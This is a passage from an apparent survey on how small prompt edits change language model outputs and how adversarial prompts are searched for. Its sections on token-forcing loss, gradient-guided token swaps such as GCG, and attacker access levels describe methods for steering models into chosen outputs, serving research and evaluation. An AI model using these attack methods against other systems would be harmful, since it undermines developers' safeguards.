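# Sensitivity of language models to small prompt changes, and the search for adversarial prompts

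## How a model reads a prompt, and what an adversarial prompt is

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The text that a user or developer gives it is the prompt, and the model's answer is its continuation of the prompt. Two prompts that mean the same to a person can get different answers, sometimes because of only a changed separator, an extra space or a synonym. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone edits the prompt without changing its meaning. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody deliberately searches for, by hand or with a program, because it makes a model behave in a way its developer or user did not intend.

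Three questions connect prompt sensitivity with the search for adversarial prompts. The first is how much small edits to a prompt affect the model's response. The second is why programs that follow gradients easily fool image classifiers but are less effective on text. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a measured quantity changes for a very small change in the input numbers. The third is whether adversarial prompts are better found by a search that follows gradients or by one that proposes whole texts and scores the model's response.

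### From text to tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the token for the word that follows it.

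Splitting words into pieces is a compromise between making every character a token and making every word one. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* counts 20 tokens in the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." with characters, 4 with whole words, and 5 with pieces of words. Whole words give the fewest tokens but need a huge vocabulary to cover rare words. The number assigned to each token is an arbitrary label, and a model works only with the tokenizer it was trained with. Different models can split the same text differently. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says the new tokenizer produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The same edit may therefore change two models' tokens in different ways.

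A single space can change a model's score on a multiple-choice test. The prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The tester can either put the space after the colon at the end of the prompt or join it to the letter. The text looks the same on the screen, but in the Llama 3.1 models a bare "D" is token 35 and a "D" with a space in front is token 423, so the choice changes both the prompt and the tokens whose probabilities are compared. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both options on 15 models and found that this choice alone shifted accuracy by as much as 11%. Joining the space to the letter worked better, even though the list of answers in the prompt uses the bare letter.

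A likely reason is that in ordinary text a space is usually tokenized together with the next word, so a prompt that ends with a separate space token ends where the model has seldom seen a token end. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) examines the general problem that the end of a prompt forces a token boundary, which biases the next prediction.

Tokenizers differ in how they handle spaces inside a prompt. *TokSuite* (2025) describes some that merge any run of spaces into one, so a doubled space is lost before the model receives the prompt. Others use one token for each space, or have special tokens for runs of spaces. Several token sequences can also decode to the same string. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of a word and its leading space, which can be a single token or a space token followed by the word without the space.

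### From tokens to an answer

The model converts each token number into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. According to Anthropic, 4,096 numbers per token is a common size in models with public weights. Training tends to place the embeddings of tokens with similar meanings near each other. The embeddings of "D" and " D" may well be close together, but they need not be equal.

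A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model's output erratic when it appears in a prompt. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes this to the token appearing too rarely in the training text for the model to learn a stable embedding, the vector that represents the token. In June 2023 Willison described a favourite, token 23282, which is " davidjl". When Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, asked GPT-4 to repeat "davidjl", it answered "jndl". In a 2024 study, Li and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model what it knew about "TheNitrome", and it began to describe curry. With a space after "The", it correctly described a game studio. The study covered 182,517 tokens in seven models and looked for glitch tokens as dense clusters among the embeddings. A later method, GlitchMiner, uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.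 To address glitch tokens, *GlitchPatch* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and splits the offending text into different tokens.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. From the final vector at the last position the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score for that token as the next one. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ after prompt $x$, its probability is

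$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Random decoding draws a token according to the probabilities, often after dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature; a temperature close to zero amounts to greedy decoding. Either way the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

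The logits and probabilities change continuously with the embeddings, but the chosen token can change abruptly. If "yes" has a logit of 5.0 and "no" has 4.9, an edit that moves one of them by 0.2 can reverse the answer under greedy decoding, and every later token then depends on the new word. With random decoding, an unchanged prompt can also give different answers, which complicates experiments, so *Mind the Gap* switched it off.

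An early difference can grow or shrink as a model generates more tokens. This can happen over many steps in reasoning models, which generate tokens internally before the visible answer, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains. When *Mind the Gap* had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reason before answering, the gap between the two space conventions fell from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.5, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the answer letter.

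### Ordinary edits and searched edits

Let $E(x)$ be the set of permitted edited versions of a prompt $x$, and let $L(x')$ measure how far the model's output on an edited prompt $x'$ is from the desired output. Average-case sensitivity is the mean of $L(x')$ over edits chosen without regard to their effect. Worst-case sensitivity is the maximum, $\max_{x' \in E(x)} L(x')$, and finding it takes a search.

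Ordinary edits to a prompt can change a model's answers a lot, even when nobody has searched for an edit with that effect. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), a model answered 500 opinion questions with about half "agree" and half "disagree" when the separator was a line break. When a double bar replaced the line break, 92% of its answers were "disagree".

Still, the average effect of random changes can be a very poor guide to the largest effect a change can have. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. When they instead optimised the changes to cause errors, it got none right, even though the changes had a standard deviation only about one sixteenth as large. Testing a model on random variations, however many,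 therefore doesn't rule out a search finding a change with a much larger effect.

For images, the set $E(x)$ has a natural definition. For example, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, so that the picture looks unchanged, and the attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that language models have neither a natural $E(x)$ nor a clear test of success. An attacker can usually submit any text, so the prompt need not resemble an innocent one, and whether a free-form answer counts as a failure is a matter of judgement. Under a naive definition, an attack would succeed if the model repeated an objectionable sentence when asked to, although this would reveal nothing. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a search reaches its goal, therefore depends on who or what judges success.

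### The token-forcing loss

One way round the vagueness is to choose an exact piece of text and search for a prompt that makes the model produce it. If the target consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the token-forcing loss of a prompt $x$ is

$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Each term in the loss treats the earlier target tokens as though the model had already produced them. Because the target is known, a single run of the model over the prompt and target together gives all the terms. The loss is zero if the target is certain, and about 13.8 (using natural logarithms) if the target is one token with a probability of one in a million. If the total loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, greedy decoding must produce the target, because the token probabilities multiply to more than one half. Each probability must then exceed one half, so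 no other token can be more likely at any step.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used harmless targets of this kind. A model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", a closing bracket becomes likely. The search has to find tokens to put in front of "Barack" so that "]" comes next. Carlini and colleagues had first found such solutions by brute force, so they knew that when a search failed, it had missed a solution that existed.

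For broader goals, the loss is only a proxy, because it rewards a particular opening, and a model can produce that opening and then say something else. Carlini and colleagues saw a few cases in which the model produced the target phrase and immediately retracted it.

How much of this a searcher can compute depends on access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

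- With white-box access the searcher has the weights and can compute the loss, its gradient and anything else inside the model.
- With black-box access to output scores, the searcher sends prompts and gets back logits or probabilities. That is enough for the loss itself, but gradients are out of reach except as estimates from many queries.
- With black-box access to text alone, the searcher sees only what the model wrote.

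The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls the two black-box settings "score-based" and "decision-based", and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. The level of access matters in practice because commercial services tend to withhold scores. *Mind the Gap* covers only open-weight models because proprietary ones do not provide the full set of next-token logits.

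### Why researchers expected gradients to work on text

People were deliberately fooling classifiers before deep learning. NIST's history of such attacks includes work from 2004 on linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently began using gradients to construct misleading inputs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) did so in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples". For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the classifier $f$ gives $f(x+r) = l$. They found one for every image they tried, usually too small to notice. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker without a model's weights could use a substitute model to create such images.

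Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why it was so easy. Take a linear model with weights $w$, and allow each input number to move by at most $\epsilon$. Moving every one of them in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. A photograph may have 150,000 input numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.01$ the output rises by 10.5, although no single pixel value has visibly changed. Deep networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same trick, with the gradient of the training loss $J$ in place of the weights:

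$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\eta$ for the change to the image. The method needs only one gradient computation. On handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with changes that were visible but left the digits easy for a person to read. Later methods took many small steps instead of one and worked better. Defences have lagged behind these attacks. Rando and colleagues call robustness even to these small changes largely unsolved, and theorists are still studying how widespread the weakness is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

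When researchers turned to language models, they treated them much like image classifiers, as Nasr and colleagues recount. This was reasonable because a language model is also a neural network, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the token-forcing loss with respect to the embeddings just as it does for pixels. Carlini and colleagues also had direct evidence that a language model can be steered through its input vectors. They attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, in which a component turns the picture into vectors that enter the language model alongside the token embeddings. They adjusted pixels along the gradient and forced the chosen output in every case. They conjectured that a better search would achieve the same with text alone.

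The text search methods available at the time fell far short of that. Carlini and colleagues tried two of them on the bracket-style test cases, which always had a solution, and the better one found a solution about one time in nine. Goodfellow's argument suggests a reason, since it depends on thousands of inputs that can each change slightly in a chosen direction. A prompt has perhaps a few dozen tokens, and each can only be replaced with another whole token, whose embedding may be some distance away. Later in 2023, the method GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) partly confirmed the conjecture by using gradients to shortlist token swaps and then measuring the loss of each candidate.

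## Experiments that reword a prompt and measure the change

In a rewording experiment, the researcher writes several prompts that ask for the same thing, runs the model with each prompt on a test with known answers, and compares the results. Most disagreement in this field is about how to compare the results. The same answers can look stable or unstable depending on the measure and the rule for marking an answer correct, and some differences would appear even if the prompt stayed the same.

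### Measures of sensitivity

The simplest measure is the spread, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define as the gap between the best and the worst score over a set of equivalent formats. For formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a test set $D$ and a score $m$ such as accuracy,

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

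Suppose a model gets 62%, 70%, 55% and 68% of a test right with four prompt formats. Its mean accuracy is 63.75% and its spread is 70 − 55 = 15 points. The standard deviation, which some researchers report instead, is about 6.8 points. The spread depends only on the best and worst formats. Adding a format can widen it but never narrow it, so a spread over 30 formats is not comparable with one over ten.

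Both figures come from averages over the whole test, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. A model could score 70% with each of two formats but miss entirely different questions, so the spread would be zero even though its results differed on 60% of the test. Other measures compare answers question by question. PromptSensiScore, from *ProSA* (2024), averages the difference in score over all pairs of prompts for each question, then averages over the questions. If a model answers a question correctly with three of four formats, three of the six pairs differ and the question contributes 0.5.

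The index in *POSIX* (2024) uses probabilities, so it also detects changes too small to alter the answer. The researcher takes the model's answer to one prompt and measures how much that answer's log probability changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the first. The index is the average size of this change per token over all pairs of prompts. If a ten-token answer has a log probability of −5 after its own prompt and −8 after the other, the pair contributes 0.3.

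Errica and colleagues (2025) proposed two scores for classification tasks. Sensitivity measures how much a model's predicted label for an item changes across rewordings of the prompt, and it can be computed without knowing the correct labels. Consistency measures how similar the model's predictions across rewordings are for different items of the same true class. If two complaints belong to the same class but a model labels one "billing" and the other "delivery" under every rewording, the model has low sensitivity and low consistency.

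### Early experiments with formats and instructions

Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples first, and kept the examples the same throughout. Their grammar treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator and a slot for the text. Varying the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering produces formats that a person might plausibly use and that mean the same by construction.

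With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. In a fifth of the tasks, every Llama 2 setting had a spread of at least 15 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training on following written requests) did not eliminate this sensitivity to format.

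Testing every format on every question is expensive, so FormatSpread tests one format at a time on a small batch of questions. After each batch, it updates its estimate of that format's accuracy and picks the next format by a random draw from the current estimates. It spends half of its budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst, and needs only black-box access to the model. For GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats at an average cost of under $10 per task. The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats it found had a median of 6.4 points across tasks and a maximum of 56.

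In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instruction itself. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases and human annotators removed the faulty ones, which left about 240 per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. The experiment covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances. Replacing the single word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, the next size up, by 46%.

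Mizrahi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different instructions rank the models in the same order. They used Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings agree and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.87 over 25 tasks, and only two tasks showed strong agreement. In 15 tasks, at least one pair of instructions gave rankings that disagreed more than they agreed. Chance probably produced some of these pairs, because they are the most extreme of the 28,680 that 240 instructions make, and each instruction was tested on only 100 questions. A significance test across all the instructions is better evidence, and it found differences in performance beyond chance in 21 of the 25 tasks.

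Cao and colleagues (2024) built RobustAlpacaEval to find the worst wording of each individual request. According to Alkaeed's summary in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), even strong models did substantially worse with the worst wordings, which were often impossible to predict. Scoring each request by its worst wording is stricter than taking the lowest score over a whole test. In the example with four formats, the share of questions the model answers correctly with all four is at most 55% and could be zero. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but cannot identify which will work best.

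### Separators, typos and paraphrases in newer models

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and question marks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. On a test of common sense, the gap was larger for Llama 3.1 70B (40 points) than for the smaller 8B version (29 points).

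GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?", a spread of 45.6 points. The "?" result was atypical. The mean across all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which implies that "?" alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A score of 33% is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model may have stopped answering in the expected form, since a change of separator is very unlikely to have removed its knowledge of the subjects tested.

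*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of prompt edits on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models. Word-level edits include typos, merged words and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. Added context can be a persona or an emotional phrase. Other edits are paraphrases written by GPT-4o. In a check of sampled edits, 99.8% of judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst edit of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

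| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lower the accuracy of all these models by about the same amount, while padding mostly affects the open-weight ones. Paraphrases have almost no effect except on GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning and might be less affected with more. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising its wording. When they had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy improved, but typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered it by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the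 written reasoning.

They then estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. The variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathrm{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathrm{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first part of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second comes from questions whose result changes with the wording. A question that the model gets right in half of the versions adds 0.25 to the average that makes up the second part, while one that it always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing. The second part was roughly half of the total variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording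 because each prompt ran only once, so the second part includes any variation between identical runs.

The order of two names in a question can change a model's answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as which of two rivers is longer, using six wordings and both orders of the names. The order affected the answers more than the fame of the rivers did. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose.

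Rewording can also improve results. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) includes a study of paraphrase types, such as changes in word choice or sentence structure, across five models, 120 tasks and 3.24 million prompt-example pairs. When the instructions were reworded, models did better on average by 6.4% at writing titles, 6.3% at summarising and 6.0% at completing texts. Anyone who picks the best of many rewordings should test it again on new questions, since part of its lead may be luck.

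Alkaeed tested five older models on 100 medical exam questions. Changing the vocabulary lowered the share of valid responses by about 2 to 3 percentage points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by about 5 to 6. The share that followed the formatting instructions fell by 2 to 7 points. These declines are modest and concern valid and well-formed responses more than correct diagnoses, though Alkaeed concludes that such models often break down when the syntax changes. With 100 questions and a rate near 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so some of the smaller declines could be due to chance. At least one edit also changes the meaning, replacing "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

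Three other experiments found little or no effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had models choose whether to attend first to a living being or an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions, and two other models rejected any rewording that changed the meaning. The remaining 262 produced no statistically reliable shift in the four models tested. *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded the tool instructions of a forecasting agent, which changed accuracy by at most 1.95 points, up in two domains and down in one. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how readily models give in to pressure from a user, the variance was 0.45 between wordings and 1.43 between models. All three used clean paraphrases, which also had little effect on most models in *Brittlebench*.

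### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Many older experiments used log-likelihood scoring, which counts the most probable of the listed options as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. If a new format makes the model more likely to begin with "The answer is", the probabilities of the option letters alone may reflect incidental formatting details, even though the model would go on to give the right answer. Similarly, strict text matching marks a correct answer wrong if the phrasing is unexpected.

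Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring rules create much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a second language model as judge. The judge saw the question and decided whether the model's response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of about half a point.

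In mathematics, Hua and colleagues found that the conventional scoring program, which simplifies formulas and recognises equivalent expressions, produced results as stable as the judge's. This suggests that strictness about form causes the instability elsewhere, and that a careful program can avoid it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) kept log-likelihood scoring but gave each option the score of its most probable paraphrase. That narrowed the score gaps in its experiments by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC tests and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. This correction is far smaller than the one Hua and colleagues report.

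Hua and colleagues also had annotators mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which they take as a sign of robustness. But for the other 27%, at least one template changed the result, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the share was almost half. Average accuracy can stay nearly constant despite these changes, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but the changes still matter to a person who asks only one question.

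A model used as a judge may also be sensitive to its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judge models and 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judge had to answer with a single label, so lenient or strict reading of free text could not affect the result. The study also ran each instruction twice unchanged. The measure was the share of items that got the same verdict under both wordings, minus the share that got the same verdict when the wording was repeated.

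Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It lowered agreement by 5.7 points when they judged facts, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest effect of practical importance. They did not count models from the same developer as independent evidence, because such models tend to share weaknesses. After this correction, only the drops for coherence and facts were reliably above 2 points. Among recent models, rewording lowered agreement on coherence by 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 18 points for Claude Opus 4.7.

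A single template error can exaggerate the sensitivity an experiment measures. In an earlier version of the same benchmark, since withdrawn, one template accidentally reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that correctly followed both this template and another appeared to contradict itself.

Smaller studies also found unstable judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini on two of ten questions and of GPT-4.1 mini on three. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether features of a judge's prompt, such as role, syntax and length, predict how well different models agree when they use it. None did better than random groupings, so there is no obvious rule for writing a reliable prompt.

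None of this restores Gemma's 65-point range. Comparing an answer with a supplied solution is easier than rating coherence, and the results hardly changed when Hua and colleagues replaced their Gemini judge with GPT-4o mini. However, their templates were well-written paraphrases with different answer formats, and they did not test typos or stray characters. In *Brittlebench*, models wrote out the letter of their answer instead of being scored by log-likelihood, and word-level edits still lowered their scores by 6 to 9 points. The two sets of results are consistent if current models handle clean rewording well and damaged text less well.

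### Differences between identical runs

A rewording experiment needs a control that repeats the same prompt, even with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests run together. The difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

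Researchers ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. Two runs of the same prompt under different settings would typically differ by about 10 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Calculating in 32-bit precision reduced the standard deviation to zero on AIME and 0.12 on MATH500. The two models that do not write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME.

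Users of a commercial service cannot control these settings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) identifies the batching of different users' requests as a main cause of varying output, and cites tests in which repeated runs at temperature zero differed in accuracy by double-digit percentages. A researcher who ran each prompt only once would attribute such differences to the wording.

Studies can control in several ways for variation that occurs even when the wording stays the same. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculated one standard deviation over ten random seeds with the same wording and another over 30 wordings at temperature zero. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automatic reviewers of scientific papers, repeated its original prompts on 30 papers before trying variants. Across all its measures, only one change in ranking involved two systems that were distinguishable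 under the original prompts, and every system scored about 0.97 on that measure.

Subtracting the noise can make a less consistent judge look better, as two judges in *JudgeSense* show. Llama 3 8B always gave the same coherence rating when the prompt was repeated, but did so for only 66.8% of summaries when the wording changed, a loss of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating for 67.0% of summaries when the prompt was repeated and 61.6% when the wording changed. It lost only about 5 points, although its ratings were less reproducible in both conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from a result if the judge gives the same rating less than 90% of the time when the prompt is repeated.

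### How noise widens a spread

Even if every answer is perfectly repeatable, a test contains only a sample of the questions that it could have asked. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 65% with each of ten formats, so the format makes no difference, and a researcher scores each format on its own random set of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{500}} \approx 0.021,$$

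or 2.1 points. The largest of ten normally distributed values lies on average about 3.08 standard deviations above the smallest, so the expected spread is about 6.6 points. With 30 formats it would be 8.7. A researcher who looked only at the best and the worst score would report sensitivity where there was none.

Using the same questions for every format removes most of this. Suppose any two formats give different results on 10% of the 500 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The difference between two formats then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.10/500}$, or 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 for separate sets of questions. The expected spread over ten formats falls to about 3.1 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models near 50% must differ by about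 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Sclar and colleagues tested each prompt format on the same questions, up to 1,000 per task, so the 6.6 points cannot be compared directly with their median of 7.5. Still, taking the best and worst of ten measured scores inflates any spread, and some of the smaller spreads could be largely noise, though the larger ones could not. The separator results are even less likely to be noise, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. With that many, sampling noise over 30 separators would produce a spread of less than 2 points, and the measured spreads were 18 points or more. Testing on more questions would not reveal how much of those spreads comes from the scoring.

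### Consequences for model rankings

Comparing models on one fixed prompt can favor some of them, because the same format may not suit every model. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's results correlate only weakly between models. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points, switching to a different format had a 14% chance of reversing the order by at least 2 points. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they tested in first place by choosing the separator.

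In *Brittlebench*, a single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including swaps between models that performed almost equally. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the correlation between the rankings before and after the edit was 0.87 to 0.91 for edits that split words or added spaces around punctuation, and 0.63 to 0.67 for edits that added quotation marks or line breaks.

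Better scoring helps more on some tests than on others. For the four open-weight models that Hua and colleagues scored both ways, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Adding three commercial models raised the GPQA Diamond correlation to 0.90, presumably because strong and weak models are easier to rank than similar ones.

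A lead of a few points between two models can come from the prompt format alone. If format effects have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, as in the example with four formats, and are unrelated between two equally good models, the difference between their scores on one randomly chosen format has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. A 5-point lead is then weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging over ten formats reduces the standard deviation to about 3 points, whereas adding questions reduces only the sampling noise. Developers face the same problem when they choose between prompts, and *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) examines how noise in a test changes the ranking of candidate prompts.

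Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing models with many prompts and summarizing the scores in a way that suits the purpose. The average over many instructions is suitable for comparing general robustness. A company that will write and test one prompt for its product may care more about a model's best result, and for a service where the public writes the prompts, the worst results matter too. The choice of summary can change how models compare. In one of their benchmarks, with the best instructions, models based on Llama matched those based on T5, but they fell behind on average because they did poorly with many of the paraphrases.

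## Analyses and interventions that explain the sensitivity

An edit to a prompt changes a greedily decoded answer only if it moves the logits by more than the gap between the top two tokens. Researchers can measure that gap, and it accounts for much of the instability in long answers. Explaining why a typo or a different separator moves the logits as much as it does is harder. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations, and the most useful evidence comes from interventions that change the supposed cause and test whether the sensitivity falls.

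### Near ties between tokens

Suppose a model is choosing between two options with logits of 2.0 and 1.9. Their probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so the first option has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%, and the second has 47.5%. If a prompt edit changes the difference from 0.1 to −0.1, each probability moves by only 5 percentage points, but greedy decoding now picks the second option. If the difference were 3.0 instead, the same 0.2 reduction would lower the first option's probability from 95.3% to 94.3% and leave the answer unchanged.

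The best counts of near ties come from research on rounding errors, where the prompt stays the same. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) examined speculative decoding, which saves time by using a fast method to draft several tokens that the full model then checks all at once. The result should match ordinary greedy decoding, but checking several tokens together rounds the logits slightly differently. Across 30,000 generated tokens, the median gap between the two highest logits was 3.0, and only 1.1% of the gaps were 0.023 or smaller. The text diverged at 47 points, all of which were near ties of this kind, and 25 of them were exact ties.

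*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives how often a small random disturbance changes the leading token. The paper concerns models with compressed weights, but the derivation does not depend on where the disturbance comes from. If each logit moves independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap between the top two moves with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Averaging the chance of a reversal over all gaps gives, for small $\sigma$,

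$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of gaps near zero, meaning the share of tokens per unit of gap.

*Vega-Fafnir* (2026), another study of rounding in speculative decoding, found gaps of 0.25 or less at 10.2% of tokens in answers to easy science questions, which implies a density of about 0.4. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives a flip rate of 2.3% per token, or about a 90% chance of at least one flip over 100 tokens. This is only a rough guide to what an edited prompt would do, because a rewording is not random noise and may push many logits in the same direction.

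### From one token to the rest of the answer

After the first changed token in the answer, the model is continuing a different text, even if the two prompts had almost the same effect up to that point. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) calls the rest of the answer a cascade. If an answer has $T$ tokens and the first difference comes at token $t$, the cascade is $T - t$ tokens long.

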